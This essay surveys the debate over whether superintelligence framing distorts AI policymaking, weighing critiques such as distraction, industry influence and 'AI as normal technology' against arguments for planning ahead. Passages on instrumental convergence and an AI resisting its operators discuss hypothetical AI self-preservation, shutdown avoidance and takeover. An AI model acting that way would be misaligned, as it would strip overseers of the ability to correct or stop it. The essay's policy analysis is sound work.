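# Does superintelligence framing distort AI policymaking and planning?

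## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet. Superintelligence framing is the practice of presenting AI policy mainly as a response to the prospect of superintelligence, whether as a danger, a prize or a race. For decades, only a few philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers discussed the idea. By September 2026, a bill to outlaw superintelligence had been introduced in the United States Congress.

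Critics hold that the framing misleads officials about AI, distracts them from harms AI already causes, leads them to adopt the wrong rules and gives more influence to AI companies. Defenders reply that laws and institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for superintelligence to arrive will act too late. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good part of it comes from people using the same few words for different things.

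### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skill as well as science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and perform worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used a more demanding definition, requiring AI to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also noted that such rankings assume that intelligence can be compared between systems, which a sceptic may deny.

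Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compared companies' definitions in *Pathways to AGI* and found no agreed one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best specialist in the world, which are very different standards. According to leaked documents, Microsoft and OpenAI at one point tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan call the company definitions "political instruments" because the wording a company picks directs investors and regulators towards some capabilities and away from others.

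*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A catastrophe that everyone survives can therefore qualify if humanity never recovers its prospects. Superintelligence and existential risk are separate ideas. Someone can expect superintelligence and think it will be safe, or fear that much weaker AI will help a terrorist start a pandemic.

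A frame is a choice about what a subject is mainly about, and it makes some remedies look natural and others odd. To someone who sees a chatbot as a consumer product, the obvious tools are safety standards and refunds, whereas someone who sees it as a step towards superintelligence would more naturally think of licences, inspections and perhaps a ban.

### How the word reached politics

The core argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces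 more capable AI, which then does more of that research.

Chalmers writes that Good's article was largely unappreciated at the time, although Good was an eminent academic, and that later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to change that. It set out at length why a superintelligent system would be hard to control and how it might take over the world in pursuit of its goals.

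Two open letters followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The word "superintelligence" appears only in a note, as the title of Bostrom's book. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", and several of its proposed remedies, such as watermarks, audits and liability for harm, make sense without the idea of an intelligence explosion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was narrower. It announced a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction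 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The demand had become stricter by October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The 2023 letter had based its limit on a product anyone could buy, while the new statement based its limit on a capability nobody had yet produced.

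Legislators then borrowed the language. In March 2026 the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) drafted a bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders published, for a moratorium on new AI data centres. Its findings quote both of the institute's letters, although neither had asked for a halt to construction. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence itself, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Progressives in Congress saw the ban as a top priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates too (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). AI risk had become a partisan issue, with some of those candidates already giving speeches on it while President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates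 race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*).

### Danger, prize and race

People who agree that superintelligence is coming can want opposite things from a government. Good's own paper already presented it as both an urgent prize and a danger. Its abstract opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The paper's best-known sentence describes the machine as the last invention people need ever make, and quotations, including Chalmers's, often stop there. Gizmodo printed the rest of the sentence, in which Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

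Framing superintelligence as a danger leads to pauses, bans, licences and tests before release. Framing it as a prize leads to public money for research, fast permits for power stations and data centres, and light rules. On this view, if superintelligence would bring the benefits Chalmers lists, a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, then people die each year it is delayed who could have been saved.

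The race form concerns who builds superintelligence first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states handle superintelligence roughly as they once handled nuclear weapons. Their plan has three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Deterrence rests on the threat that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees the project as destabilising, by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking the data centres. They think the AI superpowers already face this threat. They share the fear behind the danger form, but their plan gives much of the work to defence ministries and intelligence services, whereas the danger form would give it to a regulator.

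A moratorium on data centres is prudent if superintelligence is framed as a danger, wasteful if it is framed as a prize, and close to surrender if it is framed as a race. One critic may complain that talk of superintelligence leads to bans, and another that it leads to deregulation. Both may be right, but they are objecting to different framings, and evidence against one framing may not count against the other two.

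The forms can also turn into one another as a message spreads. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes how this might happen. A campaigner warns that superintelligence is coming and that strict regulation is therefore necessary. Listeners keep the first claim and drop the second, which excites investors and speeds up the work the campaigner hoped to slow. The study presents this as a plausible mechanism but did not measure whether it happens.

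### Four ways a frame could distort policy

Superintelligence framing distorts a policy or plan by making it worse than it would have been under another available framing. This could happen in four ways, and a government might be affected by one without the others.

One kind of distortion is false belief. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). A government that had planned on that forecast would have spent its money too early. Sceptical forecasts can also mislead planners. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, but Fletcher and Khan note that by 2026 Anthropic's president was suggesting that some commercial models had already reached a kind of AGI.

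Another is lost attention. Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for six hearings on AI and gives five of them to the loss of human control. Software that wrongly flags benefit claimants as fraudsters may then get no hearing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this distraction argument in sources including a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. The argument holds only if hearings on extinction displace other hearings, and if those other hearings would have dealt with harms AI already causes rather than unrelated subjects.

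A government can also believe the right things, attend to the right things and still choose a bad rule. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks is AGI. If Anthropic's president is right, this wording might ban products already on sale, which is a far larger step than banning AI that outperforms every human. Cappelletti's account of the bill has only "exceeds". The choice between the two wordings may determine whether the ban covers a great deal of the software industry.

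The last way superintelligence framing could distort policy is by affecting whom officials listen to. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the 2023 extinction statement, and by September 2026, Colvin reports, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight of their industry. An official who accepts that superintelligence is the problem may conclude that the people building it understand it best, ask them to help write the safety tests, and end up with tests that their companies pass easily and smaller rivals cannot afford. That would be undue influence, but the signatures alone do not show it, because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other academics signed the same statement, and a company's advice can be both self-interested and correct.

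### Compared with what?

Calling a policy distorted means comparing it with the policy the same government would have made under a different frame, which nobody can observe. Every government has a frame, so none can serve as the control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an essay on AI and the balance of power, concedes that officials often reason from established categories, and often successfully, but argues that AI strains the categories they have inherited. An official who classifies AI as "software" is also betting that no future AI will fall outside that category. Trump's "HOAX" is a frame too, and it came with a policy: Trump said that he was "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs".

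Doing nothing is not neutral either, because a government that postpones AI policy keeps whatever rules happen to apply, and those rules reflect older guesses about what computers can do. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) answered people who thought it too early to regulate by pointing out how much de facto AI policy already existed.

AI policy decisions should be judged by the odds at the time they were made. A town that builds a flood wall and never has a flood may still have decided well if the risk was high enough when it built. Likewise, a plan for superintelligence is not a distortion merely because superintelligence comes late, nor is it wise to ignore superintelligence merely because nothing has gone wrong so far. Bostrom argued in 2013 that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify. That is correct, but it does not tell a finance ministry how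 large the risk is or how much protection against fraud and biased decisions to give up in order to reduce it.

Independent audits of AI systems and clear liability for harm make sense whether one expects superintelligence in three years or never, so it hardly matters which framing led legislators to adopt them. Distortion is a concern when different framings lead to different policies, as with bans, secrecy, or large sums spent on one kind of risk and withheld from another.

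### What evidence could settle

Several steps separate a frame from a law. People hear the frame, some change their minds, officials take up the subject, and a legislature may or may not act. Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these steps.

Arguments can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether any official reasons that way. Tests of AI systems can show whether a belief about machine learning was true of particular models on a particular date, and the date matters a great deal in this field. Forecasts and expert surveys record what informed people expect, but they provide little evidence of whether those people are right until the predicted date arrives, which can take a long time. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030, and that forecast is still unresolved.

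Experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of a message, because researchers randomly assign people to read either a warning about superintelligence or something else. But they typically measure the opinions of ordinary adults a few minutes later. Surveys of officials and counts of news stories, hearings or grants provide evidence closer to government. They show where attention went, but it is hard to tell from them why it shifted. A policy history can trace a sentence from an open letter to a draft bill, and can sometimes establish who attended the meetings, but historians cannot observe what would have happened without the letter.

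Scenario exercises, in which participants make decisions in an imagined crisis, can expose gaps in a plan and show how officials behave under pressure, although everyone knows the crisis is invented. Earlier technologies offer cases with known outcomes. But whether AI resembles nuclear weapons or electricity is close to what the two sides disagree about, so the choice of precedent can assume the answer.

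Changing public opinion, persuading officials and changing the law are different achievements, but evidence of one is often presented as evidence of another. The Future of Life Institute released a national poll with its 2025 statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its poll deserves some caution. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show what caused those opinions. Nearly a year later, by Cappelletti's account, Congress had done little to rein in the industry and the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass. Meanwhile, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches" for AI, an order that needed only his signature.

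## Arguments that the framing misleads policymakers

Years before ChatGPT existed, critics complained that talk of superintelligence was a distraction. In a 2016 article in *Nature*, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about AI's future were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already in use. In a 2023 editorial, the journal extended the complaint to politics, arguing that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. It added that a small group of executives and technologists ends up dominating the debate.

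### The distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, sets out this reasoning in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, helps AI companies keep public debate on future risks, and leads politicians to aim laws at future systems.
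2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and his co-authors dispute both premises. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so their objections need as much checking as the argument they dispute.

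Funding for generative AI did rise, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for the year before. The co-authors see no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and worried people at the same time. They are probably right about the main cause, but promises of superintelligence do appear in sales pitches. At the White House launch of the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank presented superintelligence as a benefit rather than a danger, telling President Trump to expect AGI within his term and superintelligence after that, according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

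Swoboda and co-authors argue that AI executives probably owe their influence to money and existing power. They point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions in their fields, usually by playing down risks.

The co-authors also find little evidence that companies keep the debate on the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a clear example of the behaviour critics describe. Testifying to Congress in 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today" and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.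 This was only one hearing, but it was an important one, and Altman won praise from both parties for candour.

Both sides of the dispute over laws cite President Biden's executive order on AI. Swoboda and co-authors note that it dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan grants that the Biden order mentions civil rights and labour but points out that its most forceful duties fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Both descriptions are accurate, but the duties an order can enforce are a better measure of what a government has done than the subjects it covers.

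O'Shaughnessy makes a similar point about the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so companies promised little about the reliability of products already on the market. This gap mattered less over time, as people began using newer models that the commitments covered.

The logic needs repair in two places. As written, the first premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing, but a critic of the framing needs only one of them. If politicians neglect biased benefit software in favour of hypothetical systems, it doesn't matter whether venture capital also went up. Rebutting individual effects therefore weakens the argument less than it appears to, unless every rebuttal succeeds.

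Critics who call superintelligence a distraction also have to argue that present harms deserve the attention more. Whether they do depends partly on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come.

Swoboda and co-authors dispute the second premise, replying that attention is not always zero-sum. They cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics groups held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. These trends are weak evidence, because interest in present harms might have grown faster without the competition. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no such trade-off in ordinary readers' concerns. Swoboda and co-authors accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. O'Shaughnessy argues that policymakers could in theory handle both kinds of risk, but limited time and political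 capital often force them to choose. That seems right for a legislature, which can pass only so many AI bills in a session, and less so for a large civil service.

### Who gains from the talk

The heads of AI companies signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, which seems contrary to their commercial interests. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that such warnings have the same commercial effect as boasts because both present AI as supremely capable. In its view, this sustains investment in data centres and favours the few firms that already control the computing power and the data.

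AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote the deterrence plan *Superintelligence Strategy*. Schmidt dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI offers the best chance of solving it. People who promoted technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the fix would work, but people who promise that AGI will find one do not, because nobody can say in advance what a vastly more capable machine would come up with.

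AI Now also worries that framing the subject as AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know things about how a hospital should use a diagnostic tool that software engineers do not, but when the subject is AGI, engineers are treated as the authorities on hospitals as well. O'Shaughnessy argues that treating superintelligence as a security matter similarly moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented.

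O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes furthest and calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan writes that forecasters have put human-level AI a couple of decades away since the middle of the twentieth century, and that this suits the industry because the date is close enough to justify huge investment now but far enough away to put off accountability. Meanwhile, employers use handheld devices to dictate the movements of warehouse workers, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, suffer trauma from the material they screen. Ordinary labour law could help both groups, but O'Sullivan argues that such remedies look quaint to anyone who expects work itself to disappear.

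There is good evidence that AI companies gain from these expectations, but the evidence that companies encourage them for that reason is mostly circumstantial. Even if they do, the expectations could still be right. AI Now also claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, but the article it cites, in which Geoffrey Hinton explains why he came to fear the technology, is weak support for such a broad claim. If boasts and warnings both count as promotion, it is hard to think of anything an AI company could say about its technology that would count against the theory. A better test would be what companies lobby for when a particular bill is being considered.

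O'Sullivan's own account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 complicates the argument. The board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman came back while the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set superintelligence rhetoric aside when it clashes with capital. If so, the companies' power comes from their money, and a government that stopped talking about superintelligence would still face the same companies with the same money.

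### A goal nobody has defined

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI worsens these traps. The paper was written for researchers, but one co-author also addressed policymakers in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, arguing that AGI distracts them from better-defined goals they could reach in the near term.

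The trap that matters most for law is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. Two ministers might both promise to prepare for AGI when one means a machine that can do most office jobs and the other means something like a new species. A related trap is presuming value-neutrality, or treating a definition as purely technical when it reflects a judgement about what matters. OpenAI's definition, for instance, is based on economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people value.

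The framing can also encourage bad science. Researchers have used the word "imagination" for a model's ability to link objects to their visual surroundings, and benchmarks for "language understanding" may not measure understanding. If a regulator ties a legal requirement to such a benchmark, the requirement could take effect at the wrong time. Incentives make this worse through what the paper calls the "goal lottery", in which money, fashion or luck determines which goals a field pursues. Researchers chase top benchmark scores because high scores bring prestige and funding, even when they predict little about how a system performs in use.

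Generality debt is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that are harder to fix later. A benefits office takes on generality debt when it buys a "general" AI system to put off deciding what it needs the software to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight different things that machine learning researchers mean by generality, from handling many tasks to doing something that surprises people. The last trap, normalized exclusion, is close to AI Now's complaint. A few companies set the goals for AGI because large models cost so much to train, even though AGI is supposed to serve everyone.

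Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to drop AGI as a goal, even if it is better defined. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work may avoid some of the traps. They still object partly because AGI appeals to people as a single unifying aim, while they want the field to have many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities.

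The paper is right that a law should not depend on an undefined term, and the two wordings of the Sanders bill show how much difference such a term can make. It is less convincing about what causes problems such as chasing benchmark scores and building face recognition that fails on Black people. Both are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI, and the paper doesn't measure how much AGI talk has added to them. If the field must have one overall goal, the paper suggests "the support and benefit of human beings", which is vaguer than any definition of AGI. It also allows, in a footnote, that a strong shared goal may be crucial for coordinating action on something like the climate crisis, and people who expect superintelligence think AI is such a case.

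### Is superintelligence an illusion?

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, thinks a better definition would not help, because AGI is an illusion. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller finds three linked fallacies in doom scenarios: that a machine's intelligence could be unlimited in its generality, that machines would have humanlike motives, and that calculation alone gives power over the world. He published the argument in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

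A system far better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion could do great damage even if it was very bad at other tasks, such as plumbing. The case for worrying doesn't depend on a machine being good at everything without limit, though some enthusiasts write as if one could be. Mueller's first point is therefore a stronger objection to their rhetoric than to the underlying argument.

Critics who object to anthropomorphism say that people project human drives, such as the will to survive, onto software. The standard answer is Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Even without human drives, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. But this answer assumes that the system pursues goals persistently and across many situations, and whether a particular AI does so has to be tested. Mueller is right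 to reject the assumption that every intelligent machine would behave this way, though that does not show that none would.

Mueller's argument about calculation and power is stronger. Swoboda and co-authors discuss a version of it from Blake Richards and others, who note that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and construction until somebody had automated the whole economy, which gives people many chances to intervene. Swoboda and co-authors reply that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at persuasion and planning, so it would probably find ways around this dependence. This reply relies too heavily on the definition, because a system more persuasive than any human could still fail to persuade people. Mueller's argument is still vulnerable, however, because a machine doesn't have to seize power if people hand it over, and companies have strong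 commercial reasons to connect capable systems to bank accounts, code and machinery.

Mueller would regulate AI by application, so that employment law covers hiring software and medical regulators cover diagnostic tools. This lets people who know each field set the rules, and it addresses harms that are already happening. It works badly against terrorists, who won't seek a regulator's approval. The approach also doesn't follow from the three fallacies. Even if superintelligence is impossible, a fault in a model used by a thousand products may be easier to fix in the model than in each product, and someone who expects superintelligence can still want strict rules for hiring software.

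O'Shaughnessy argued more cautiously in 2023 that the idea of imminent superintelligence rests on doubtful assumptions: that more data and computing power would keep producing better models, that companies could keep paying for them, and that statistical methods could match the breadth of human intelligence. The evidence for this argument is now dated. For example, O'Shaughnessy noted that huge investments in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off, but by November 2026 even critics of superintelligence framing were describing self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. AI Now repeated the claim that AI can only reflect, compress and remix what people have made, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that AI systems now prove open mathematical conjectures. Arguments for sceptical policy that rely on the limits of AI need revising whenever systems overcome those limits.

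### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a case that holds even if AI progresses rapidly. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions, rather than the technology itself, determine what happens, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They offer this view of AI as a description of the present, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

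The prediction rests on distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion, which commentators often conflate. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion is the spread of the products into everyday use. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

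Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A firm has to check whether the tool makes mistakes, retrain its staff, change how it bills clients and satisfy its insurers and regulators, and a more capable model can do only some of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large economic effects to take decades, even if invention is fast. They think people will stay in control of AI and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

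*AI as Normal Technology* describes this future as the median outcome and puts no probabilities on it. This limits its use for policy, because governments prepare for floods and epidemics much worse than those of a median year. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that even slow change can be unlike anything earlier technologies brought. It also suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is an argument from motive and no better than the one about companies' profits.

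### How preparing could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the other critics, who mostly say that planning for superintelligence wastes attention or serves the wrong people. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because these would leave society less able to cope with the dangers it does face. They mainly object to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands.

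*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the argument. It concedes at the start that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. It relies instead on resilience against attackers, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

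Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, they write, but at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent. The basic techniques are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. Some good models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Restrictions therefore delay the spread of AI only a little, and a government that wants a longer delay has to keep extending them, to open-weight models, then to paid online access, and perhaps to the movement of researchers.

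The restrictions also apply to defenders. For years, programs that search software for security flaws have been far faster at it than people, and anyone could download them. Attackers used them, but so did the people who wrote the software, who had full access to their own systems and fixed many of the flaws. If a government had restricted those tools, many of those flaws would have remained. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, argues that defences against superintelligence also concentrate power and that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden. A society that meets dangerous capabilities gradually can adapt to each one. If it relies on nonproliferation instead, a single breakthrough that makes models cheap to train could bring all of those capabilities at once.

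Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts much more against broad, lasting limits on access than against short delays. A government could strengthen the defence by giving hospitals, power companies and software makers a new model some weeks before everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, saying that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also regard export controls on chips as a modest measure.

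Strengthening defenses also works better against cyberattacks than against biological ones, because a software company can send out a fix overnight and there is no equally fast fix for the human body. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These measures are worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI, but the essay does not show that they would be enough. The examples also don't involve an AI that resists its own operators. Better hospital security might be little use against a system that outmatched everyone defending the hospital, so in this case the recommendation depends on the prediction that no such system is coming.

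Someone can reject nonproliferation and still take the danger seriously. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with AI safety advocates that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that somebody would try, and that society is not ready to stop them. Toner disagrees only with their conclusion that the answer must be strict limits on access.

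The largest difficulty with resilience is practical, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. A legislature has to fund it, and dozens of agencies, companies and local authorities have to work together for years, which the US federal government is not good at. It had taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both camps accept. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Where the realistic alternative to restriction is doing nothing, the case against restriction is weaker than it would be in a country already securing its hospitals and power grids.

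### The position in November 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that "AI as Technology", without the word "normal", would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also wrote that they had never meant to make adapting to AI sound easy.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation and restated the view for a period of faster progress. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They want policy to centre on resilience, with alignment as one defence among several.

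The title refers to a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who put their effort into slowing the technology down. People in the opposite corner see the obstacles clearly and want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner that takes both seriously. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly everything, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials and ask how to make them faster.

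Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. Narayanan had earlier told O'Reilly that it would follow the usual patterns of technology, and in the 2025 essay they saw no need to look further ahead because they rejected any sudden takeoff. They now plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning. They think AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but that a "growing chasm" separates those from long, messy ones. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If reviewers start accepting such papers, the case for a bottleneck inside the laboratory will weaken, although hospitals, courts and law firms may be as slow to change as ever.

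## Arguments for planning ahead under uncertainty

One argument for planning ahead is that governments work slowly. If a rule takes three years to develop, officials deciding whether to start should consider what AI may be able to do when the rule takes effect and for as long as it stays in force. Towns plan schools this way, based on how many children will be five when the building opens. Officials can accept this argument even if they don't expect superintelligence.

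### Lead time

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the delay. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and ChatGPT came out nineteen months into that period.

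Much of the delay came after the vote. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, reports that nearly a year later only a few had notified the Commission of a contact point. Technical standards were late too, which helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026. Those rules cover AI in hiring, education, policing and migration, where critics of superintelligence framing most want governments to act. Governments therefore need to start early on rules against present harms as well.

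AI changes a lot in the three years a government can take to make a rule. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR tracks the longest software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Over three years, it would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and about 500-fold if it doubled every four months. Either trend could stop, but a legislator who drafts a rule for today's systems is also predicting that it will stop now.

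In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues describe the pacing problem, in which innovation outstrips the capacity to regulate it. One reply is that governments move fast once something has gone wrong. After a computer worm spread across the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* uses the case to argue that governments should not wait for AI's equivalent of the worm. But the case can also support waiting if the first AI accident is likely to be mild, because the worm's author meant no harm and it did fairly little damage.

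A government can restrict a company with a single order, but training inspectors and developing a reliable safety test take time. The lead-time argument is therefore stronger for expertise and institutions than for prohibitions, which officials can draft in advance and hold until needed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Starting early has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, works in ways outsiders can't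 inspect, and spreads across many sectors at once, so that failures can cascade.

Defenders of planning mostly worry about the second half of the dilemma, acting too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that evidence of a risk may arrive only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) add that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They note that opponents of regulation used calls for "evidence-based" policy to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. That history doesn't show that people who ask for evidence about AI are stalling. Their better argument is that the first AI rules should help people find and study the risks. A government that wants evidence before it regulates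 has little reason to object to rules that produce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also says that policymakers should use evidence from prediction and modelling as well as from observed harm.

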